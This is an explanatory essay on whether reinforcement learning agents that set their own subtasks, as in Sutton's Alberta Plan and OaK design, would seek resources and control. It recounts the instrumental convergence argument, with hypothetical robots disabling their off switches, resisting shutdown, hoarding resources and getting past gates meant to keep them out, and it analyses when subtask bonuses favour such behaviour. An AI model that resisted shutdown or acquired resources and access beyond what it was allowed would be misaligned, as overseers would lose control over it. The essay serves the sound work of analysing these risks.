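# Self-set goals and curiosity in agents that learn from experience: would they seek resources and control?

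## Agents that learn from experience and the worry about instrumental drives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to obtain more of a numerical signal, the reward. A person usually decides what the agent should learn to do, but some researchers want agents that also set their own goals. Such an agent would choose something it might learn to bring about in its surroundings, practise until it could, and keep the skill for later. The best-known research programme of this kind comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found the field. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from their own experience, whereas language models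 learned from text that people wrote.

Separately, some philosophers and AI theorists argue that a capable agent with almost any goal will find it useful to gather resources and keep control of its situation. Agents that set their own goals seem especially worrying because no person has chosen or checked those goals. Whether they are depends on how the goals arise and what determines when the agent acts on them.

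### The parts of the agent

A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate how such an agent works. Many times a second, it receives an observation made up of a camera picture, the state of its bump sensor and its battery charge. It responds with an action, which sets the speed of each wheel and the brush. It also receives a number, the main reward, say one point for each gram of dust it picks up and minus ten for each collision with a chair leg. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) define the agent's ultimate goal as maximising the total of this reward over time, and they expect all learning to be based only on observation, action and reward.

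The robot cannot see the room behind it, so it needs a running summary of its past experience, called the state. Each component of that summary is a feature, such as "battery nearly full" or "kitchen door open". The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state. A world model (Sutton and his co-authors call it a "transition model") predicts the next state and reward from the present state and a possible action. With a model the agent can plan. It imagines an action, predicts the outcome with the model, evaluates that outcome with the value function and adjusts its policy. Planning runs in the background while the policy continues to choose the robot's actions.

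Something like a goal of the agent's own first appears in the value function. The robot earns no points while it sits on the charging dock. Suppose it collects one gram of dust, worth one point, each minute, has five minutes of charge left, and can run for an hour on a full battery. If it keeps cleaning, it earns five more points and then its battery runs out. If it drives to the dock, it gives up at most five points now and can earn sixty afterwards. With enough experience, the value function will assign a high value to a full battery and the policy will send the robot to the dock, although nobody wrote a rule about charging or attached a reward to it.

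Three choices in the Alberta Plan bear on what follows. The first concerns time. In a task that never ends, a plain total of reward grows without limit, so much of the plan works with the average reward per step. If r̄ is that average, the value of a state s is

v(s) = E[(R₁ − r̄) + (R₂ − r̄) + (R₃ − r̄) + …],

the expected sum, starting from s, of how far each later reward will lie above or below the usual. The sum has no last term. Another choice is what Sutton and colleagues call temporal uniformity: the agent learns, plans and constructs its subtasks at every time step, with no special training period. An agent of this design never reaches a finished version that a developer could examine once and approve. Lastly, their agent may hold several policies, each with a value function of its own, and some of these may maximise quantities other than the reward. That is the opening through which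 self-set goals enter.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and the convergence thesis

Philosophers call a goal final if an agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it because it helps with something else. For the vacuum cleaner, the main reward is the final goal, and a full battery is an instrumental one.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless someone explicitly counteracts these "drives". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these raise the chance of success for a wide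 range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. The same reasoning applies to each, and Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates it with a chess robot. A robot that values only playing chess will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also seek space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them lets it do more of what it values.

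### Three things that people call drives

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower might resist. Bostrom notes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies. For agents that learn from experience, the word is also ambiguous. It can mean a way of earning the main reward, a subtask the agent sets itself in order to learn a skill, or an intrinsic reward that a designer has built in. A vacuum cleaner that keeps returning to a power socket might be doing so for any of these reasons, and the remedy would depend on which one it was.

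The drives Omohundro and Bostrom describe are means to an agent's other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example in Scientific American of a robot told only to fetch coffee. It has a strong incentive to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee when switched off, not because the incentive is innate or people put it there. A developer therefore cannot find the incentive in the code and delete it. A competent agent will develop it again as long as the main reward favours it, and Omohundro expects such an agent to treat barriers as problems to work around. But an agent values a means only as far as it is useful. A robot vacuum cleaner powered by a mains cable has no reason to value its charging dock. Bostrom notes that an agent has reason to guard its final goals but will routinely change its subgoals when it gets new information. The danger comes from the main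 reward combined with the agent's abilities and the opportunities in its surroundings.

A subtask does not have to be useful when the agent takes it up. The vacuum cleaner might select the feature "kitchen door open" and set itself the task of reaching a state where that feature is high. The solution is an option, which is a way of behaving (push low on the door, near the handle side) and a rule for when to stop (the door is open). The robot may not need to enter the kitchen that day, but it practises because the skill lets it plan in larger steps later, with "open the door" in place of several hundred wheel commands. Sutton explained the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026 with a film of a baby going from toy to toy, finding out what each could do, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

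Practising subtasks carries some risk, since a robot that experiments with doors may damage them or let the cat out, but more of the risk comes from the skills the agent accumulates. Hu (2026), in *Turing laureate Richard Sutton: AI should evolve by itself like a baby* (in Chinese), reports that at a conference in July 2026 Sutton described an agent that learns, for each relevant feature of its state, a skill for controlling and attaining that feature. He also spoke of handing the power to define subproblems entirely to the agent. In a plain sense this is a design for acquiring control. But the agent acquires a set of skills, and an agent that has learned to open doors need not be set on opening them. The option stops when the door is open. In the Alberta Plan, an option whose model never proves useful in planning should also eventually disappear, along with its subtask. A subtask is more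 worrying if it can override the main reward, which depends on details of its construction, or if it teaches the very skill that some way of getting the main reward requires.

An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience or learning, using a formula the designer supplies. The formula might reward surprise, or learning progress, which is the rate at which the agent's predictions or skills are improving. Sutton favours something like this. In an interview published in Chinese (Jin, 2026, *In conversation with Sutton, the father of reinforcement learning*), he said that a baby turns to the next problem once it can learn nothing more from a toy, and that an agent able to measure its own learning progress and turn it into an internal reward would be a transformative design.

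Curiosity of this kind differs from the curiosity that the convergence thesis predicts. Bostrom points out that information has no value to an agent, as a means, if it will never affect a decision, and that an agent may prefer less knowledge when knowledge uses up resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that learns only as a means to other goals can likewise stop learning when it no longer serves them. An agent that is rewarded for learning has no such reason to stop, because learning is one of its final goals. It also has reason to seek more sensors, computing time and places to explore, and to keep operating, because all of these help it learn more. The risk now comes from the designer's reward formula, which people can inspect, unlike the coffee robot's interest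 in its off switch.

### What "open-ended" adds

A goal is open-ended if there is no level or moment at which its pursuit stops. "Pick up as much dust as possible" is open-ended, so an agent with that goal can always use another battery, whereas "clean this floor once and return to the dock" ends when the agent has docked. Sutton uses the word differently. In The Tech's report of his lecture, "open-ended abstraction" is an agent's capacity to keep forming new concepts and skills, which an agent could have even if each of its goals came to an end. The main reward in the Alberta Plan, however, is open-ended in the first sense, because the agent maximises it over a life with no fixed end, even though each option that serves it stops.

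Setting an upper limit on a goal does not by itself remove the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that the batch is faulty, and each check, with any repair it calls for, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. If the agent treats the effort of each check as equivalent to losing 0.001 in probability of success, it checks once and stops. If it counts that effort as no loss and has nothing better to do, it keeps checking forever and has a use for any resources that make further checks possible. A modest goal therefore leads to modest behaviour only if the agent counts additional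 effort as a loss, or if a separate rule ends the pursuit. An option does have a rule for stopping, but the agent then chooses what to do next and may choose the same option again, so what governs that choice matters more than the shortness of each run.

### From the Alberta Plan to Oak Lab

In 2022, Sutton and colleagues presented a twelve-step plan for the next five to ten years of research, and they expected to revise the steps. The first six steps concern learning that continues throughout an agent's life, without a world model. Steps seven to nine add models and planning. The agent begins to set itself subtasks only at step ten. Step eleven, Oak, adds processes that continually assess features, subtasks, options and models and replace those of little use. In step twelve, one agent amplifies the intelligence of another, which may be a human. Sutton and colleagues do not discuss instrumental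 drives, and they address possible harm in one sentence, where they grant that every powerful technology can be abused but say they are convinced that more far-sighted intelligence will be good for the world overall.

Sutton has since developed the eleventh step into a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge", and has presented it in a series of talks. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), lists three special features. All components learn continually. Each learned weight has its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to a new example, and the agent learns these step sizes too. The agent also keeps creating abstractions in a cycle: it constructs a feature, poses a subtask from it, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with the model. The blogger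 galtay, who summarised Sutton's talk at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, found it "informal and unpolished", like someone explaining ideas not yet fully worked out.

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game developer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab. According to Constantin (2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*), the company aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Its investors include Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Amplify (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital, and Amplify*). In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed spoke of growing slowly to "maybe a handful or two or three" people. Sutton also takes part in a "robot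 kindergarten", a non-profit project in Beijing that is developing robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error.

No complete OaK agent exists. Sutton said at MIT that he could show no large-scale example, mainly because reliable continual learning is still missing. Conventional neural networks that keep learning tend to forget what they knew or lose the ability to learn anything new. The plan's second step addresses this problem, and Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he hopes for vastly better methods within a couple of years. In the same interview he said that the field has no agent that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Javed limited this to models with abstractions that the agent has discovered itself, which is a safer claim and the one that matters for OaK. In July 2026 Sutton conceded that the design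 cannot be implemented yet and, in Hu's account, said that general AI may be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. For now, any judgement about what an OaK agent would pursue has to rest on the design and on experiments with its parts.

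## How an Alberta Plan agent sets and solves its own subtasks

Sutton wants to build as little knowledge of any particular world as possible into an agent. He imagines a core design of about five pages of code, according to The Tech. That is too short to list the doors, chargers and staircases an agent will meet, so the agent has to work out for itself what is worth learning to do. In OaK it does this through the repeating cycle that leads from a new feature to a plan. A few lines of arithmetic in the middle of the cycle largely determine how far a self-set goal can pull the agent away from its main reward.

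### Constructing features

The cycle begins with the agent making new features, one of the least settled steps. In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues expect the agent to do this by combining old features. A vacuum cleaner might combine "in the hall" with "light from the left" to get a signal that tends to be high when the kitchen door is open. The agent can store and gather data on only a limited number of features, so it must also test them and drop the weaker ones to make room.

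One concrete method is continual backprop, which Sutton described to Sequoia Capital. Backprop (short for backpropagation), the standard way to train a neural network, traces each error back through the network and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The weights start out random and varied, and training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which ones help. A feature that starts as one of these units may never correspond to anything people have a word for.

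### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three components. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The termination condition, β, gives the probability of stopping in each state. The initiation set, I, contains the states in which the agent may start the option. In the paper's example of opening a door, the initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. In another example, a robot might start the option of docking with a battery charger only when the charger is in sight, and stop when it has docked or lost sight of the charger.

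While following an option, the agent picks an action according to π and observes the new state. It then stops with probability β, and otherwise picks another action. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step. An agent can therefore choose among options as it chooses among actions, predict the results of both, and mix them in one plan. An option can also include other options, so "clean the kitchen" might include "open the door".

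Options can have time limits, which end them even if they never reach their intended state. The agent can also abandon an option partway through. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can do better than its own plan by using the results of its planning to decide when to interrupt options.

This framework works with any set of options but does not specify which ones an agent should have. Even a maze of 72 cells with four possible moves in each allows 4⁷², or about 2 × 10⁴³, fixed ways of behaving, not counting the different ways of stopping. A subtask narrows the choice, because the agent then needs only the option that solves it best.

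### Posing a subtask that respects the main reward

To compare different types of subtask, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express them all as general value functions. Where an ordinary value function adds up reward, a general one can add up any quantity, which they call the cumulant. It can also stop adding at a moment the agent chooses, and it then adds a one-off stopping value for the state in which the agent stopped. The value of starting in state s is

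v(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … + γ^(K−1)c_K + γ^(K−1)z(S_K)].

E is the expected value, c₁ is the cumulant on the first step, K is the step on which the agent stops, S_K is the state it stops in, and z is the stopping value. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later amounts count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward on the eleventh step counts for about 0.90 of the same reward on the first. Their tasks end, and they use this discount, whereas the Alberta Plan mostly uses the average reward.

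The cumulant, c, and the stopping value, z, define a problem. A candidate solution is an option, which consists of a policy and a stopping rule (Sutton and colleagues leave out the initiation set for simplicity). So the agent only has to fix c and z to set itself a subtask. A shortest-path subtask has a cumulant of −1 on every step and allows stopping only at the destination. Curiosity-driven subtasks use other cumulants. Sutton and colleagues propose keeping the main reward as the cumulant and changing only the stopping value.

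Such subtasks are called reward-respecting. Any main reward the agent gains or loses while the option runs still counts. The stopping value also includes the agent's estimate of the main reward it can expect from the state where the option ends. An option that reaches its feature but leaves the agent in a state with low expected main reward therefore scores poorly.

For the subtask of attaining feature i, the stopping value is

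zⁱ(s) = w·x(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ⁱxᵢ(s).

Here x(s) lists the values of all the features in state s, xᵢ(s) is the value of feature i, and w lists the features' weights. The product w·x(s) multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the agent's estimate of the state's value on the main task. The second term subtracts feature i's contribution to that estimate, wᵢxᵢ(s). The third adds it back with a larger weight, the bonus weight w̄ⁱ, which is one of the largest values wᵢ has taken over time. The stopping value therefore exceeds the ordinary estimate by (w̄ⁱ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s). This difference is the stopping bonus, and it is zero when the feature is absent because xᵢ(s) is then zero.

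Suppose the vacuum cleaner's value function has two features. "Battery charge" runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 10. "Kitchen door open" is either 0 or 1. Its weight is 1 today because the kitchen is fairly clean, but it has been as high as 6 after someone baked bread, so the bonus weight is 6. The battery is half full and the door is shut, so the present state is worth 5.

If the robot can push the door open at no cost, it ends in a state with an ordinary value of 5 + 1 = 6 and a stopping value of 5 + 6 = 11. If pushing the door drains the battery to a tenth, the stopping value is only 1 + 6 = 7. And if the robot can reach the door only by ramming a chair leg, which costs 10 points of main reward, the total is 11 − 10 = 1. Stopping with the door still shut is worth 5, so the best solution to the subtask "get the kitchen door open" is to leave it shut. (A bonus weight of 20 would make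 the collision worthwhile.)

The agent uses the same comparison to decide when to stop an option. In each state, it stops the option if the stopping value is at least as large as its estimate of what it would get by carrying on.

Without a bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same problem as the main task, and solving it would teach the agent little. The agent can also use the bonus to decide which features are worth a subtask. If a feature's weight never changes, the agent can learn its worth once and has nothing to prepare for. Sutton and colleagues therefore recommend features whose weight varies between high and low, so that the agent can learn the skill in advance and have it ready when the weight rises. For example, an agent can learn to open a door in advance because the door opens the same way every day, even though the value of what lies behind it changes.

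Many resources fit that description. A charged battery is worth a lot to the vacuum cleaner when the floor is dirty and very little when there is nothing left to clean, so "battery charge" could well be among the first features to get a subtask. The agent would then learn to charge itself because charging sometimes helps with the main reward. This skill is very different from hoarding electricity, because the option ends when more charge is no longer worth the effort.

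### Learning the option in two rooms

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld, a maze made of square cells. It has two rooms joined by a single hallway cell, with 72 cells in total besides the goal. The agent starts in one room and the goal is in the other. On each step, the agent moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A grey field lies between the start and the hallway, and every step that ends inside it gives a reward of −1. All other steps give 0. A single step into the field subtracts as much as the goal adds, so the best route goes around the field and takes 18 steps. With a discount of 0.99, the goal's reward is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843, at the start.

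The subtask was to attain the feature that equals 1 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else, with a bonus weight of 1. Because all the agent's estimates of main-task value were still zero, stopping in the hallway was worth exactly 1, the same as reaching the goal. The agent learned an option that walks around the grey field and reaches the hallway in 12 steps, which makes the subtask worth 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895, from the start.

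In the second room, the option heads for the hallway or the goal, whichever is nearer, because both are worth the same. From a cell just beyond the hallway, it turns around and walks away from the goal. It would be a poor guide to the whole task, even though it counts every point of main reward. It is useful only if something else decides when to use it.

The agent learned the option without trying to reach the hallway. It wandered at random, choosing each direction a quarter of the time, and learned off-policy, which means learning about one way of behaving while following another. It multiplied the update from each step by the probability that the option would have chosen that action, divided by the probability with which the agent chose it. For example, where the option would go down three-quarters of the time and never up, a random step down counted three times as much and the agent ignored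 steps up. Over 100 runs, the average estimate for the starting cell first fell, because the early policy was nearly random and led into the grey field, and then rose to the correct 0.895.

In this experiment, the subtask had no influence on the agent's behaviour while it learned. A larger world would probably be different, because a robot that drives about at random will rarely open a door. Sutton's example of a baby with its toys also involves trying things on purpose. The ninth step of the Alberta Plan has "exploration" in its title, but its description deals with the order in which the agent considers states when it plans. The plan does not specify how much an agent should change its behaviour to practise its subtasks. Much of the immediate risk from self-set subtasks depends on this, because an agent that learns only from what it happens to do takes no extra risks for the sake of its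 subtasks.

### Learning a model of the option

Next the agent learns a model of what the option does. The model's reward part predicts the total main reward collected while the option runs. Its transition part predicts the features of the state where the option stops, discounted for the time taken. From the starting cell, an accurate model of the hallway option predicts a reward of 0, because the route avoids the field, and a hallway feature of 0.99¹², or about 0.886. It predicts 0 for every other cell.

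The agent learned this model, along with models of its four single-step actions, during 50,000 steps of random wandering. Sutton and colleagues stopped the learning at various points to test how well the agent could plan. After about 20,000 steps its plans were close to the best possible. Further training made the model more accurate without improving the plans much.

When an option's outcome is random, the transition part of the model predicts the average outcome. If an option ends half the time in one hallway and half the time in another, the model predicts 0.5 for each, a state that never occurs. This does no harm if the value function is a weighted sum of features, because the value of the average outcome then equals the average of the outcomes' values. Predicting an average would be harder to justify with a neural network that combines features in more complicated ways, which is one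 reason Sutton and colleagues suggest keeping the simple value function and giving it better features.

Models of this kind take a lot of memory. With 72 features, one option's model needs 72 × 72 weights for the transition part and 72 for the reward part, or 5,256 in total. If every feature had its own subtask, option and model, the total would grow roughly as the cube of the number of features, so an agent with a thousand features would need about a billion weights. More compact models may be possible, but an agent with fixed memory will still have to limit the number of subtasks, so the Alberta Plan turns only the highest-ranked features into subtasks.

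### Planning with the model

The planner picks a state and looks one option ahead. For each option (including the single-step actions), it adds the main reward that the model predicts along the way to the estimated main-task value of the predicted outcome. It then moves its estimate for the state towards the largest of these totals:

new estimate for s = the largest, over all options o, of [r(s, o) + v(n(s, o))].

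Here r is the reward part of the model, n is the transition part, and v is the current value function for the main task. Suppose the planner has already computed the hallway's value as 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. A single look-ahead with the hallway option then gives the starting cell its correct value, 0 + 0.886 × 0.951, or about 0.843. A planner that uses only single steps has to pass the same information back through twelve cells, one at a time.

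The agent uses the stopping bonus to decide what to practise, but when it plans, it judges the resulting option only by the main reward it expects along the way and afterwards. From a cell just beyond the hallway, the hallway option leads back to a less valuable place, so the agent would step towards the goal instead. An agent built this way can learn many skills for their own bonuses and still use each one only when it serves the main task.

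Sutton and colleagues compared planning with this option, planning with a shortest-path option to the same hallway, and planning with the four single-step actions alone. The planner had accurate models and eventually found the best policy in all three cases. It was much faster with the reward-respecting option, but slower with the shortest-path option than with no option. They suggest two possible reasons for the slowdown. Adding an option raises the number of look-aheads per state from four to five, and the extra look-ahead is wasted if the option is rarely part of a good plan. The shortest-path option is rarely part of one because it goes straight through the grey field.

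### Four rooms and three rivals

Sutton and colleagues also tested the idea in a larger, harder maze, where four hallways connect four rooms and moves are no longer reliable. The agent goes in its chosen direction two times in three and in each of the other directions one time in nine. The researchers gave the agent a reward-respecting subtask for each hallway. They compared the resulting options with shortest-path options to the same hallways and with options produced by two well-known discovery methods.

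One of these methods produces eigenoptions by analysing which states lead to which in the agent's experience. The analysis yields a series of patterns, each of which gives every state a number. Each eigenoption earns an intrinsic reward for moving towards states with higher numbers in its pattern, and it ignores the main reward. The other method, the option-critic architecture, has no subtasks. It starts with random options and gradually adjusts them so that the agent collects more main reward.

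Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions, and option-critic options. With single-step actions alone, planning began more slowly than with eigenoptions, then overtook them and finally reached a slightly higher score than any other method. The score was the planner's own estimate of the starting cell's value, and with several methods it rose above the largest value actually possible, a known fault of planners that keep picking the largest of several noisy estimates. The small difference at the end may therefore mean nothing, but the experiment does support the conclusion that good subtasks make planning faster.

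Option-critic performed poorly even though its options also pursue the main reward. In the maze, it learned to reach the goal reliably. But it learned only from the states its own behaviour took it to, so its value estimates were unreliable elsewhere, and the planner considered states from all over the maze. It also gives no bonus for stopping in one place over another. As a result, it rarely learned four distinct, useful options, and some of its options looked like random wandering in most of the maze. To learn useful skills, the agent needed a reason to aim for different places as well as the main reward, and the stopping bonus supplies one.

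These experiments are small, and people did some of the work an OaK agent would have to do. They chose the hallways as subtasks and gave every cell its own feature. They also ran the steps one after another, whereas OaK would run them all at the same time, continually. Sutton and colleagues call subtasks for attaining features arguably the most novel and least proven idea in the paper.

### Keeping what is useful

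OaK completes the cycle by continually replacing its less useful parts. When the agent deletes a subtask whose option has never helped in planning, it creates a new one for a feature that has not yet had a subtask. It also re-ranks the features as their usefulness changes, which can displace older subtasks.

Sutton and colleagues call an option useful if, in at least one state, it has the largest total in the planning calculation. Since that calculation involves only the main reward, the agent keeps a subtask in the long run only if it helps obtain more of that reward. The agent would eventually drop a subtask such as spinning in circles.

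This test filters out pointless goals, but not useful goals that people don't want the agent to have. An option for reaching the charging dock would pass, and so would one for getting past a gate meant to keep the robot out of a dusty room. The skills that Omohundro and Bostrom worry about help with a wide range of tasks. They would have the largest value in many states, so an OaK agent would keep them as it would any other good skill.

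The details of how the agent would cull options are still missing. It needs a way to decide which states to plan about, because an option can look useless if the planner never considers the states where it would help. Sutton and colleagues described suitable methods for controlling this search as "yet to be invented". When the agent deletes options also matters. If it deletes whatever it has not used lately, it would lose the skill of climbing stairs to escape a flood, which may be worth keeping through many dry years.

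### The option keyboard

OaK also includes a way to combine options. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent that has learned options for several cumulants can produce an approximate option for any weighted sum of them without further learning. For example, an agent that has learned to collect apples and to collect nuts could form an option for collecting both while preferring nuts two to one.

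In the Alberta Plan's version, each subtask is a key. The agent plays a chord by giving a list of numbers that set how strongly to press each key. The plan sketches two designs. In one, the agent learns a separate option for each feature, and a chord blends their behaviour in fixed proportions. In the other, the chord defines a new subtask, to make the sum of the chosen features high when the option stops, and the agent learns an option for that combination. In both designs, the chord serves as a name for the resulting behaviour, and the world model learns what happens when the agent plays it.

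The designs could behave quite differently. Suppose the vacuum cleaner plays "kitchen door open" and "battery full" together, and the door and the dock are at opposite ends of the hall. An agent that blends the two options might steer towards both at once and get stuck in the middle. An agent that treats the chord as a single problem could learn to open the door first and then drive to the dock. The second design is more capable but requires more learning.

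It also loosens one of the restraints described earlier. In a reward-respecting subtask, the stopping value includes the estimated main-task value of the final state. In the plan's description of a chord, the agent still collects the usual rewards along the way, but its stopping value depends only on the features in the chord. Read literally, this means that if a robot drains its battery while opening the kitchen door, its stopping value is no lower unless the battery is one of those features. The description is only a few sentences long, and a working version might well include the estimated main-task value. The planner would also still judge the finished option by the main reward.

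The keyboard greatly increases the number of goals an agent can set itself. With 20 keys that are either pressed or not, there are 1,048,575 different chords, and the number is unlimited if keys can be pressed with different strengths. Anyone who wanted to approve an agent's goals in advance could review 20 subtasks but not all their combinations.

Barreto and colleagues assumed that the agent already had some options to combine, and in early work people wrote these by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) instead uses eigenoptions, which the agent discovers from its own behaviour. Their underlying patterns are mathematically independent, so combinations of them cover a wide range of behaviour. An agent can therefore generate both its basic options and their combinations without human help, although eigenoptions do not take the main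 reward into account.

### How much of the cycle works

In the Alberta Plan (2022), Sutton and colleagues considered the methods for learning value functions and policies the best understood part of their agent. They called learning a world model "conceptually clear" once the options are given, though still difficult and little explored. They were less sure about planning, because nobody knew how to do it effectively when the agent's estimates are approximate, its options vary in length and chance plays a part. They thought perception, the process by which the agent constructs its state, was perhaps the least understood part.

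Sutton's more recent assessments are similar. In a 2025 talk on OaK, he said that some of its steps were done, that others would be done if continual deep learning worked, and that for some there were many ideas but no specific proposal. The Tech reported that at MIT in May 2026 he named continual learning and the construction of new features from earlier ones as unsolved problems. The steps from a given feature to a plan are thus much further along than the step that produces the features. This gap matters for what an OaK agent would pursue, because the features determine which goals it can have.

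Parts of the design are meanwhile appearing in other systems. *LAGO* (October 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that maintains a growing library of options. A managing agent divides a user's task into subtasks and decides for each one whether to reuse an agent from the library or create a new one. Each option has a description of its role and permitted tools, a policy that a language model carries out, a stopping condition, and a verifier that checks the result. The system also has rules for adding options, merging duplicates, and removing options it no longer needs.

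*LAGO* resembles OaK in its reusable options and its pruning, but each of its subtasks is part of a job that a person has asked for, whereas an OaK agent would derive subtasks from features of its own experience. The options in *LAGO* also have firmer limits. An option ends when its subtask is complete, verified or failed, or when it reaches a fixed execution limit, and its description lists in advance the tools it may use. In the reward-respecting subtasks of 2022, an option may use any action the agent is capable of, and only the main reward makes some actions less favourable than others.

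## When a subtask serves the main reward and when it becomes a goal of its own

In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent weighs the main reward against a bonus for stopping at a particular feature. With a modest bonus, it learns a skill that fits in with its main task, but if the bonus is large enough, it learns to give up almost any amount of main reward to reach the feature.

### How large a bonus is too large

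Sutton and colleagues tested this in their two-room maze by training the hallway option with bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. With the original weight of 1, the option goes around the grey field. With a weight of 100, it takes the shortest path, straight through the field, much as it would if the subtask left out the main reward. A weight of 10 produces behaviour between these two. With a weight of 0.1, the option still avoids the field, but in the second room it tends to head for the goal instead of turning back to the hallway.

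In an example with invented distances, the hallway is 12 steps away round the field and 6 steps through it, and 3 of those 6 steps each carry a 1-point penalty. With a discount of 0.99 and a bonus weight of b, the way round is worth 0.99¹¹b, or 0.895b. The way through is worth 0.99⁵b, or 0.951b, minus about 2.9 points for the penalties. Crossing the field gives the higher return once 0.056b exceeds 2.9, which happens when b is about 53.

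The threshold is that high because the shortcut only saves time, and each step saved is worth about one per cent of the bonus. If the field blocked the hallway completely, the agent's only alternative to crossing would be to stay where it is, which earns nothing, so a bonus weight of about 3.1 would be enough to make it cross. Developers who watch a robot only where it has an easy alternative route will therefore learn little about what it would do if someone closed that route.

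The average-reward objective changes part of this calculation if the subtask subtracts the average reward r̄ for every step the option takes. Saving six steps is then worth 6r̄, and since both routes earn the same bonus, its size no longer affects the choice between them. It still determines whether the agent crosses the field when there is no other way. Sutton and colleagues have not settled how a subtask should count time under this objective, and they also consider learning the plain total of reward together with the option's expected duration.

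An agent that follows the definition cannot pick a weight of 100 arbitrarily, because the bonus weight has to be one of the largest values that the feature's ordinary weight has taken. In the maze, the hallway is worth at most 0.951 on the main task, so a weight of 100 would mean that the agent's estimates were badly wrong. In a less regular environment, a feature can be worth a great deal once and never again. Suppose the vacuum cleaner found a kilogram of spilled flour behind the kitchen door. At one point per gram, the weight of "kitchen door open" might briefly approach 1,000. With that as its bonus weight, the robot would accept dozens of collisions, at ten points each, to get the door open. A designer could guard against this by setting the bonus weight to a level that the ordinary weight reaches fairly often, instead of its highest value.

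Too large a bonus also makes the option less useful for planning. With a bonus weight of 100, planning was as slow as with an ordinary shortest-path option, while a weight of 10 kept the advantage over planning without options. With a weight of 0.1, planning started fastest but later fell behind. A designer who looks only at performance therefore has a reason to avoid 100 but little reason to prefer 1 to 10, even though at 10 the option already accepts some penalties to go faster.

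### Would the agent pick resources?

Sutton and colleagues reserve subtasks for features whose weight varies. They do not discuss resources, but money and access often fit this condition, as battery charge does. For a delivery robot with an account for tolls and repairs, money is worth little on an ordinary day and a great deal when a wheel breaks. A key card is worth nothing until a parcel has to go to a locked floor. The robot would benefit from learning in advance how to get both.

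The same condition seems to exclude some of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. The robot needs to be switched on for every delivery, so being switched on is worth about the same at all times, and a subtask of staying on would not prepare the robot for any change. An OaK agent might therefore never set itself that subtask, but it might still avoid being switched off because its main value function gives a low value to being off. Someone who inspected only the list of subtasks would miss this avoidance.

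Whether money gets a subtask also depends on the agent's other features. If the robot has a feature for "wheel broken and money in the account", that feature's weight may hardly change, and the weight of money alone may settle too. A weight keeps changing when the features leave out something that matters, or when the agent has not finished working out the value of its situation. Sutton and colleagues expect unfinished planning to be normal and compare it to chess, where a player knows the rules exactly but can only estimate the value of almost every position. In a large world, many features would have weights that keep changing, so the agent would have to rank them to choose its subtasks. Resources that help in many plans should rank high.

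### Would a subtask for a resource end?

The task of opening a door is over when the door is open, but money can go on accumulating. Suppose a stock of money grows by g on every step, the agent gives up no main reward by waiting, and the stopping value is b times the stock. If the stock is x, stopping now is worth bx, and stopping one step later is worth 0.99b(x + g). The agent does better to wait as long as

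0.99(x + g) > x, or x < 99g.

The best option therefore stops when the stock reaches about 99g. An agent that starts with nothing waits about 99 steps, whether each step brings in a penny or a thousand pounds. The bonus weight doesn't change the stopping point, because it multiplies both sides. A more far-sighted agent accumulates much more before it stops. With a discount of 0.999, it waits until the stock reaches 999g.

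If the stock instead earns interest, growing by a fixed percentage on each step, its size does not affect whether the agent should stop or continue. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 stops at once if growth is below about 1.01 per cent per step, and never stops if growth is faster.

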